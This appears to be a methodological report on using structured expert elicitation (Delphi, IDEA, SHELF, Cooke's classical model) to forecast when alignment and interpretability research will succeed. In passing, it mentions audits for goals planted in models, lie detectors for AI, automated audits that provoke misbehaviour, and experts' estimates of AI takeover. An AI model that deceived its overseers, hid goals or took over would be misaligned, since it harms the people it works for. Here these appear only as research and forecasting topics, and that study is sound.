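A single panel is too small for most of these comparisons between question wordings. The middle 70% of AI researchers' dates for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence ranged from 7 to 50 years away. If alignment researchers disagree as widely, and their dates are log-normally distributed, the organisers would need about thirty people on each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the forecast time. That is feasible in a survey like AE Studio's, which had about 125 respondents, but not in a panel of fifteen. Organisers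 of a small panel can instead give every expert both wordings, several hours apart, and show them any contradiction. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one format to avoid confusion, but a panel has a facilitator who can clear it up.

Before the survey goes to the panel, a few people from outside it should take the survey while describing aloud what they think each question means, as AI Impacts does with its own questions. The organisers should listen for words that testers read differently, like "feasible", and rewrite them. The wording should then stay the same, because a later survey with new wording can't show whether opinions have changed. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of a 2019 follow-up by another team is hard to compare with the original because that team rewrote many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine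 intelligence.

The published result should give each format's answers separately, beside the exact question, because a summary can change the meaning even when the survey was sound. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, and asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still see no chance that most of them would. After critics objected, the institute restored the original wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

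## Running the panel: Delphi, IDEA and SHELF step by step

Once the question is final, the organisers decide how much contact the experts should have with each other. An expert working alone can't learn from a colleague's failed experiment, but a group that meets may defer to its most senior member. Three widely used protocols allow different amounts of contact. In Delphi, the experts exchange written reasons and never meet. In IDEA, they discuss the question but give their estimates in private, once before the discussion and once after. In SHELF, they meet and finish with a single distribution for the whole group.

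*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares Delphi, IDEA and SHELF for healthcare decision-makers. All three ask for the lower and upper bounds before the middle value, like the staged question in the first section.

### Delphi

RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s and by 1964 had used it to predict when future inventions would arrive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe a typical study. The experts read the same briefing, and each sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where people agree, where they differ and why the outliers answered as they did. The experts may then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats.

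Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to status, and it lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Because all feedback passes through the facilitator, a talkative expert gets no more attention than a quiet one. Repeated rounds let people who misread the question correct their answers, which removes disagreement caused by the misreading.

The weak point of Delphi is deciding when to stop. Traditionally the rounds continue until the panel reaches consensus, but Soares and colleagues found no established definition of consensus. For single values, researchers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. If the rounds continue until people agree, the agreement may only reflect fatigue. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and then averaging the experts' distributions, however much they differ. One team used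 it with three melanoma specialists and two rounds. A fixed number of rounds is better for alignment dates, because a wide spread is a legitimate result.

### A Delphi with 272 AI experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with experts from 37 countries. They asked how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by late 2030, who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible for preventing it. They didn't ask for dates. One of the risks was a lack of transparency or interpretability, and 163 panellists (60%) claimed expertise in it, more than in any other. Many may know the risk but not the research, so they would not necessarily make a good panel on when interpretability will succeed.

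Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so their response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more worried about AI than the field as a whole. Only nine panellists worked at a frontier AI company, so the panel had little access to unpublished results.

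In the first round, in September 2025, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. In October and again in November, they saw histograms of the panel's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. An AI system summarized the comments on misaligned AI, and the full comments appeared below the summary. Some experts expected severe harm, while others argued that AI has no goals of its own.

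This format could work for dates with little change. Experts could divide 100 points among "by 2028", "2029 to 2031", "2032 to 2036", "2037 to 2046", "later" and "never". The points given to "never" would give their probability that the problem is never solved, without a separate question.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for a long survey, but drop-out can look like agreement. If a panel of fifteen lost the three members with the latest dates, its median would move from the eighth-earliest date to halfway between the sixth and seventh, even though nobody had changed their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of experts who stayed with those of experts who left.

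It is harder to tell how far the panel moved between rounds. The study's supplementary files don't compare one round with the next, although the data are public and someone could make the comparison. To save time, the organisers also filled in each expert's previous answers, which made leaving an answer alone the easiest choice. Any movement may therefore understate how far people were persuaded, and little movement wouldn't prove that the experts had firm views.

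The study's rule for consensus shows how such rules can be unclear and easier to meet for some ratings than for others. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to match the median exactly. That share is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in a supplementary file. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, so the second condition is easier to meet than if the median is 3. This may partly explain why 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did.

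One item was badly framed, and after three rounds the experts still could not agree whether the risk to "AI welfare" meant harm to AI systems or harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main figures. A Delphi panel has no meeting where someone can ask what a question means, so the organisers need to find such problems in testing.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Hemming and Burgman, who have published a practical guide to the protocol, summarise its steps in *Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018). The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts, who investigate the question, clarify what it means, and privately give a best estimate with an interval around it. The experts then compare their estimates with everyone else's and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. Finally, each expert privately makes a second estimate,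 and the organisers combine these mathematically.

In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials in rare diseases, the organisers explain what an interval is and work through an example before the experts make their first estimates. An analyst then draws each expert's answers as an anonymous box plot, so that nobody judges an estimate by the seniority of the expert who gave it. The group sees all the plots together during the discussion.

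The meeting can be online. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of how African wildlife fares under different land uses, organisers held a one-hour video briefing and then emailed spreadsheets to the experts. Questions at the briefing often led the organisers to redraw the species groups before the experts made any estimates. An interpretability panel could use a similar briefing to check whether its members understand "hidden goal" the same way.

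The experts don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to identify emerging issues in the field, and aimed for a shared understanding of the terms, not agreement on the answers. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

IDEA's best-known tool is the four-step question. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, used it in both rounds. For the audit described earlier, the question might read as follows.

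1. Suppose that a team does pass the audit. What is the earliest date at which it could realistically happen?
2. What is the latest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true date lies between your first two answers?

In the last of the four steps, the expert decides how confident she is in the range she has already named. Most methods instead tell the expert to produce a 90% interval, which people usually make too narrow.

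### Rescaling one answer to 90%

Different experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organisers have to convert their intervals to a common level before comparing them. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a researcher gives a shortest time of 3 years, a longest of 16 and a best guess of 8, and is 70% confident in the range. IDEA users commonly stretch each side of the interval in proportion. With *L* for the lowest value, *U* for the highest, *B* for the best guess, *C* for the stated confidence and *S* for the standard level, the new limits are:

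- lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* = 8 − 5 × 90/70 ≈ 1.6 years
- upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C* = 8 + 8 × 90/70 ≈ 18.3 years

Her 90% interval therefore runs from the summer of 2028 to the spring of 2045.

The rule is simple but crude. If she had been only 50% confident, the lower limit would have been 8 − 5 × 90/50 = −1, which is one year in the past. Stretching the logarithms of the times instead keeps every date in the future. For a bell curve, going from 70% to 90% confidence requires widening the interval by a factor of 1.59, rather than the rule's 1.29, because the tails are thin. The choice of rule matters most for the late end of the interval.

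| Treatment of the same answer | Interval begins | Interval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Her own 70% interval | End of 2029 | End of 2042 |
| 90%, stretched in proportion | Summer 2028 | Spring 2045 |
| 90%, logarithms stretched in proportion | Spring 2029 | Mid-2046 |
| 90%, bell curve on logarithms | Autumn 2028 | End of 2050 |

The organisers should choose a rule for converting an expert's four numbers into a 90% interval before they see any answers. They should show her the result, let her correct it, and publish her original numbers too. The question assumes that a team will pass, so if she gives that a 70% chance, the interval contains only 63% of her total probability.

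### SHELF

O'Hagan and his fellow statistician Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It begins with collecting the relevant evidence, according to the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*. The organisers put this evidence into a dossier that every expert reads. For an interpretability panel, the dossier might contain the success criterion, the results of earlier audits, the number of people working on the problem and the best arguments on each side. A dossier written by the agenda's supporters could bias the whole panel, so a sceptic should check it.

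The experts then train on a practice question, as NICE DSU's *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* recommends in its adaptation of SHELF for medicine. At the workshop, each of them first makes private judgments, often by quartiles. The researcher from the previous example would go through these steps:

1. She sets limits outside which she would be very surprised to find the answer, say 1 year and 40 years.
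2. She names her median, 8 years.
3. She splits the lower half into two equally likely parts, which gives a lower quartile of 5 years.
4. She does the same with the upper half and gets 14 years.

The facilitator fits a smooth curve to these numbers. A log-normal curve with a median of 8 years and a standard deviation of 0.76 on the logarithmic scale has quartiles of 4.8 and 13.4 years, close to hers. It also implies a 5% chance that success takes longer than 28 years, a figure she never gave. The facilitator asks whether she believes that. If she doesn't, she adjusts her quartiles or the facilitator tries another curve.

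Her quartiles and her four-step answer are compatible, since the fitted curve puts about 72% of the probability between 3 and 16 years. But her 90% interval now extends to the end of 2054, nearly ten years later than under IDEA's proportional rule. Anyone comparing SHELF and IDEA panels should check how each handled the tails before concluding that the experts disagree.

*Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) also teaches the roulette method, in which an expert places chips in a row of boxes. For alignment, this has an advantage over quartiles because one box can stand for "never".

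Next the experts see one another's curves and discuss why they differ. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians estimated how long patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would survive after a new cell therapy. The therapy's trial had followed patients for only a short time, so the organisers displayed its survival curve beside each expert's anonymous extrapolation, and the group worked towards a joint estimate. An alignment panel would have no such curve to show its experts.

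In SHELF's last step, the group produces one distribution. The facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they don't have to agree on what they themselves believe. Suppose three proponents have medians of 5, 6 and 7 years and two sceptics have medians of 20 and 30. The facilitator might ask for the observer's probability of success within 8 years and then within 20, and the group might settle on 50% and 75%. A proponent can accept these figures without giving up her own view, because an observer who found both camps credible would have to allow for both. If the group instead offered a narrow range around 12 years, the facilitator should object, because none of the experts thinks 12 years is especially likely.

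The people describing the imaginary observer's beliefs are the same people who disagreed a few minutes earlier. If everyone on the panel works on the agenda, they may imagine an observer who is impressed by it. Soares and colleagues think the device reduces the risk that consensus will make the distribution too narrow, but only with an experienced facilitator. But according to the SHELF website, an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent exercise. That may be true for a single quantity on which the experts roughly agree, but it seems optimistic for alignment researchers who have been arguing with each other for years.

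### Size, cost and time

The times for IDEA and SHELF in this table, and all the panel sizes, are rough estimates for a panel with one or two questions.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size | From about ten to several hundred | Ten to twenty per discussion | Four to ten |
| Calendar time | Three to four months for three rounds | Three to six weeks | A month or more to prepare, then one or two days |
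| Contact between experts | Written and anonymous | Open discussion, private estimates | Open discussion, joint final estimate |
| Exposure to group pressure | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |
| Final result | All the individual distributions, or their average | Average of the second estimates | One distribution for the group |

The Delphi figure comes from Lorenz and Fritz, who add that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. But total fees are similar across the three protocols. At $300 an hour, a Delphi with fifteen experts who each spend an hour and a half on each of three rounds costs about $20,000. An IDEA exercise with fifteen experts who each spend five hours costs $22,500, and a one-day SHELF workshop with eight experts costs about $19,000 plus travel. The time a protocol takes matters more, because a lot can happen in AI in three months. An expert who changes her date in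 the third round of a Delphi may be reacting to a new model instead of to the panel.

Lorenz and Fritz tried to cut the cost by replacing the experts with language models, each playing a different specialist. On questions about cyberattacks and sea-level rise, the artificial panels agreed with human ones on most quantities. The gaps were largest for long-range extrapolations and other questions on which every panel was unsure, which is a problem for forecasting alignment dates. On tasks with known answers, the models' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. But when one set of estimates kept differing from the human panel's, Lorenz and Fritz used the models' written reasons to find an ambiguity in the question, and the gap closed after they fixed it. An organiser could use a model panel to find unclear wording cheaply before paying human experts.

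Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods such as SHELF where little evidence exists, because experts can learn from each other. They warn against these methods where the purpose is to decide on further research, because consensus may hide how far experts differ. Both conditions apply to a funder of alignment research. IDEA is a reasonable compromise, since the experts discuss their judgments but don't have to agree at the end. Soares and colleagues criticize IDEA in one table for a lack of interaction between experts, but their own description of the protocol includes a facilitated discussion.

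### Whether discussion improves the answer

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate and that IDEA performed well against prediction markets in early studies. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, researchers who helped develop IDEA report that it has helped experts predict which scientific findings will replicate.

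That is encouraging, though it comes from people with a stake in the method. Predicting replications is also an easier task, because the experts can read the original paper together, one may spot a flaw the others missed, and the result is known fairly soon. A panel on alignment has no such paper to examine, and no experiment will soon show who was right. Soares and colleagues, who favour none of the protocols, find little or no empirical evidence for choosing between them.

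Discussion can also make experts agree without making them more accurate. Suppose five experts begin with medians of 5, 6, 8, 15 and 30 years, and after an hour's discussion they give 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The panel's median is still 8 years, but the range has shrunk from 25 years to 3. If the true answer is 20 years, the panel was right to be unsure at first, and the discussion made it wrongly confident. A critic of the February 2026 summit survey suspected something similar had happened there.

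An organiser can't tell good convergence from bad by the numbers alone, but the experts' reasons help, so anyone who revises an estimate should write down which fact or argument moved them. Learning that another panellist's team tried a method on a larger model and it failed is a good reason to change a date. Being further from the group than expected is a good reason only if the others know something. Publishing the first and second estimates side by side lets readers judge the changes for themselves. Including a few questions with known answers, the basis of Cooke's method for scoring experts, would show whether the second round was closer to the truth.

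### When everyone knows everyone

Alignment research is a small field, and this weakens the protections that all three protocols rely on. In a Delphi with fifteen interpretability researchers, removing names may do little to hide who wrote what, because people will recognise a colleague's favourite argument. The facilitator can paraphrase the reasons instead of copying them, and can add experts from neighbouring fields so that a given argument could have come from several people. Saeri and colleagues rewarded many of their panellists with co-authorship, which made their participation public. That reveals nothing about individual answers on a panel of 272, but on a panel of fifteen it would make it much easier to guess who gave which answer.

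Experts are less anonymous during discussion. The plots in an IDEA meeting have no names, but someone who argues at length that success is thirty years away reveals which plot is hers. A junior researcher may not want to do that in front of a person who could hire her next year. The facilitator can ask every member for one reason for an earlier date and one for a later date, so that arguing for a position doesn't reveal who holds it. Dissent is even harder in SHELF because the group produces a joint estimate, so a facilitator from outside the field is almost essential.

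The experts may also have little left to tell each other. People who have read the same papers and argued on the same forums for years have already had much of the discussion that the protocols are meant to provide. Most of what they haven't shared is unpublished work, especially at the AI companies, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from mentioning it even in a closed room. The facilitator could ask before the meeting what each person is free to discuss. If they can discuss only public information, a meeting will add little, and a two-round Delphi would probably do as well with less risk of pressure to conform.

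## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A panel's forecasts can't show whether insiders who expect early success are better informed or only more hopeful. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. The organisers then weight each expert's forecast by how well that expert did on the seed questions. Cooke called this the classical model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to be tested against the answers.

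### From ten answers to a weight

For each seed question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how well her results fit those shares. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, gives the formula. With *N* seeds, expected shares *p*ᵢ and observed shares *s*ᵢ, the analyst calculates

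*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

An empty bin adds nothing to *D*, which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, *D* roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for this kind of mismatch. It has three degrees of freedom because the other three shares determine the fourth. Her calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a *D* at least as large as hers.

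Here are the steps for two experts, each with ten seeds.

| Step | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Each outer bin | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538 |
| Each middle bin | 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162 |
| Sum of the four bins | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| *D* = 20 × sum | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |

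Expert B's 90% intervals missed six of the ten answers, which would almost never happen if she were well calibrated. Expert A has the best possible score with ten seeds. If all ten answers had fallen inside her intervals, five on each side of her medians, she would have scored only 0.55, because 90% intervals should miss one answer in ten.

Experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low also score badly. Someone with counts of 2, 4, 3, 1 scores 0.31, while someone with counts of 0, 1, 6, 3 scores 0.01, although both have seven answers inside their intervals. The second expert's estimates are too low on nine of the ten questions. An optimist's estimates would show the same pattern if the seed questions asked how long research takes.

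An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true answer and every expert's quantiles, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that range that bin *i* covers, the expert's information score for that seed is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ). The analyst averages these scores over the seeds, and uses logarithms of the answers when they span several powers of ten.

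For example, if the panel's answers to a question run from 10% to 90%, the range widens to 2% to 98%. Expert A gives 26%, 50% and 74%, so each bin covers a quarter of the range, and her information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) = 0.37. Halving the width of her interval would raise this to 0.95, whether or not the interval contained the true answer.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. The table adds an expert C and assumes that each expert's intervals have the same width on every seed question.

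| Expert | Bin counts | Calibration | Quantiles | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 26, 50, 74 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 50% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 44, 50, 56 | 1.56 | 0.003 | Under 1% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 38, 50, 62 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 49% |

Expert B's information score is four times A's, but her calibration score is over 400 times lower, so she has almost no influence. Information mainly affects the relative influence of experts with similar calibration, like A and C.

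The panel's forecast is the weighted average of its members' probabilities, known as a linear pool. If A gives an agenda a 40% chance of success by 2035, B gives 90% and C gives 20%, the weighted forecast is 30%, compared with 50% for a simple average.

The last step is to set a cut-off, a calibration score below which an expert gets no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pooled forecast has the highest combined score on the seeds. Here, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove B, and one of 0.5 would leave only A. Cooke's proof that, over many questions, experts do best by stating what they believe also requires a cut-off.

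That proof does not cover each question separately, and *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) asks whether experts have a reason to be honest on every one. An expert who knew little could place one interval far too low and another far too high, make the other eight very wide, and set four of those eight medians too high and four too low. Her counts would then be 1, 4, 4, 1. Her information score would be tiny, but on a panel of people like B she could still get most of the weight. An organiser who asks for reasons along with the numbers would probably notice.

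### How much ten questions can show

Most studies use about ten seed questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulates how well seed questions distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert scores higher 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten. Telling the two apart reliably takes about twenty. If the overconfident expert's intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, even fifty seeds aren't enough.

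Ten seeds are enough to detect overconfidence combined with a strong lean in one direction. An unbiased person would be too optimistic on nine or more of ten independent seeds only about 1% of the time. This is useful in alignment, where the main worry is that people working on an agenda will consistently expect too much of it, so the bin counts are worth examining even if nobody uses the weights.

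Weights based on few seeds are also unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recalculated the study's weights for every possible set of 13 of those seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of it, depending on which seeds were left out. A funder might not want a ten-year budget to depend on one person who did well on a particular set of questions.

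### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights have a good record, although the forecasts they produce are less well calibrated than those from a simple average. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. In 32 of the 33, performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights on the seeds used to set the weights. That is a weak test, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those seeds.

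For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's seeds and scored the forecasts on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. When only 20% to 40% of the seeds were used to set the weights, performance weights won in 19 or 20 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke and colleagues later extended the 80% test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42.

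Performance weights had the higher combined score because their forecasts were narrower, which gave them a much higher information score. They were less well calibrated. In the larger set, the average calibration score on unseen seeds was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, but it may be a bad one for a funder who mainly wants to know how late an agenda could be, since a narrower forecast is more likely to miss a very late date.

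Cooke and colleagues also compared errors in the central estimate. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as giving equal weight to the experts' full distributions. They describe the first result as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means performance weighting reduced error by about 39%. It reduced error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting of the full distributions. Most of the gain came from asking experts for whole distributions, which doesn't require seed questions.

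Critics have long disputed the evidence for performance weights. Clemen tested them by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of his 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Two other researchers used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

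Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the pooled forecast always shifts away from the result it is tested on. The example is extreme, but the argument is sound, and removing 20% of the seeds should cause a milder bias of the same kind. The 26 wins out of 33 may therefore slightly understate the advantage of performance weights.

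A more basic criticism is that experts may not differ in any stable way. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that stable differences are too hard to measure to justify weighting some experts more than others. Their follow-up, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), holds that only experiments can settle the question. Most of the favourable analyses come from Cooke and people who have worked with him, although the data are public. Researchers who wrote their own versions of the scoring software have got results that don't match the standard program's, so coding errors may explain some of the disagreement.

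Cooke and colleagues tested for stable differences between experts by randomly shuffling each panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, their average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which means many panels contained people who were consistently better or worse than their colleagues. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences.

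### A seed set for alignment

Good seeds resemble the question the funder cares about, and the experts must not know the answers. Cooke and colleagues advise starting from an experiment that would answer the target question but is impractical, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. For the audit for planted goals, the organisers could plant goals in some copies of a small model, try an existing tool on them, and ask the panel how many goals the tool found.

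Three other sources could supply seeds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Example question | Where the answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications | An independent team repeats eight published interpretability experiments. In how many is the main effect less than half as large as first reported? | The organisers pay for the repeats and hold back the results | Costly, and the original researchers may guess |
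| Safety techniques on later models | A lie detector that reads a model's internal activity caught 90% of lies in its first test. What percentage will it catch in a model released next month? | A new test within weeks | Staff at the developer may already know |
| Resolved markets | Of forty closed prediction markets about AI safety, how many resolved YES? | Public records | Experts may remember, or may have traded |

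The market on 200 interpretability problems, for example, has a clear final count, but an interpretability panel might well know it. Seed questions drawn from public records should therefore be about neighbouring topics or totals that nobody has memorised.

Cooke argues that average accuracy scores can hide poor calibration, which is a reason not to ask experts for the probability that each market resolved YES and then average a standard score. In his example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days. It rains on 55% of the days when the first says 55%, and her other forecasts are equally accurate. When the second says 55% it always rains, and when she says 45% it never does. The second gets the better average score, 0.835 against 0.665. Many people would prefer her forecasts because she can tell wet days from dry ones, but her 55% doesn't mean a 55% chance of rain. Asking how many of forty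 markets resolved YES avoids the problem, because the answer is a number that falls into one of the four bins.

Questions about replications and technique scores test whether experts know how well methods hold up, but not whether they can judge how fast research moves, which the date question also requires. The organisers could add seed questions such as "Of twelve alignment methods first published in 2023, how many did a second laboratory apply to a model ten times larger within two years?" This question covers all twelve methods, including those that failed, because asking only how long the successful ones took would favour optimists.

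The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, so they should cover many models and teams. If eight of ten seeds concern the same new model and it turns out to be unusually hard to interpret, one surprise would count as eight misses, and a good forecaster could be given zero weight. A set of sixteen might have four questions about replications, four about technique scores, three about market totals and five about the pace of research. At five minutes each, they would take an expert 80 minutes.

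### Whether the skill carries over to distant dates

A researcher who can predict how well a lie detector will perform next month may be no better than her colleagues at predicting whether interpretability will succeed by 2040. The first prediction depends on knowing today's tools, while the second depends on future funding, ideas nobody has had yet, and how much of the research AI systems will take over.

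No study appears to have settled whether skill on seed questions carries over to long-range ones. That would take a panel that, decades ago, answered both seeds and long-range questions whose answers we now know. Colson and Cooke note that organisers rarely observe the quantities they asked experts about. Their tests show only that skill on some seeds predicts skill on other seeds from the same sitting. Cooke and colleagues concede that if experts' scores differ because of something particular to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the target question. Their shuffling test shows that the differences aren't due to luck, but it also uses only seeds.

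The closest evidence on later questions covers about a year. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues analysed a forecasting tournament in which 150 people answered 155 yes-or-no questions, mostly about world politics and usually resolved within twelve months. From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them. That group did better than the others in each year it existed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting its members with Cooke's method improved the results slightly more, again not significantly. This is weak evidence that skill lasts from one year to the next on questions of the same kind.

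The clinical-trial investigators judged their treatments' chances of success much better than their schedules. An alignment researcher could likewise do well on seed questions about methods and badly on questions about dates, so the seed set needs questions about the pace of research.

An expert's tendency to set narrow or wide intervals may carry over to new questions better than her knowledge does. Someone who gives narrow intervals for ten unfamiliar quantities probably does the same for a date in the 2040s, since the cause may be how she understands "95%". If so, seeds are more useful for identifying overconfident experts than for finding the one who knows the date. An organiser could use a low cut-off to remove people like expert B and give everyone else equal weight. The published result should show this forecast beside the fully weighted and unweighted ones. If the three are close,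 the choice of weights hardly matters. If they are as far apart as the 30% and 50% in the earlier example, the funder should know that the lower figure depends on trusting the seeds.

Organisers could also start collecting the missing evidence by including questions that resolve after one month, one year and three years. They could then check whether the experts who did best on the one-month questions also did best on the three-year questions. With fifteen experts, a correlation between the two rankings would have to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so several panels would need to use the same design and pool their results.

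## Combining estimates that disagree sharply

Two experts can score equally well on seed questions and still disagree sharply about an agenda. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable and that he has never been more optimistic about it. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is more worried. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses that existing methods for alignment and control have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's research as a backup plan for that case.

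Leike is optimistic partly because of Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Models released late in 2025 did much better in these audits than models from that spring. He also thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as they do, and he expects them to be able to check its work because it is in their own field. Christiano worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop", and that people may not understand it quickly enough to use it. A commenter on Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

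An organiser can't average Leike's and Christiano's views, because Leike gives no probability and Christiano's figure isn't the probability that alignment fails. Christiano explained in a comment that methods "break down" when nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks existing methods have a 70–80% chance of working in principle, but that developers may still apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. Recording 75% as his chance that alignment will be solved would therefore misstate his view.

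Estimates that assume different conditions are also hard to combine. Christiano puts the overall probability of an AI takeover close to 20–30%. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only if governments coordinate and someone invests heavily in safety work. The average of the two figures, about 16%, estimates neither the overall probability of a takeover nor the risk under Greenblatt's conditions.

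### What the interpretability researchers disagree about

The dispute over interpretability looks like a simple disagreement about whether the research will succeed. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that researchers should still aim to understand neural networks fully. He compares current methods to printing out a few values at a time while debugging a program, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects this understanding to carry over to future systems that differ from today's.

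As evidence of progress, he points to a 2022 paper that needed more than two dozen attention heads (parts of a network that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison isn't exact because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 paper explained an existing one.

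Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved the other way. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had is "probably dead" because researchers won't achieve it before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now thinks it has a high chance of a medium one. He would welcome tools that detect deceptive AI with only moderate reliability, as one safeguard among several.

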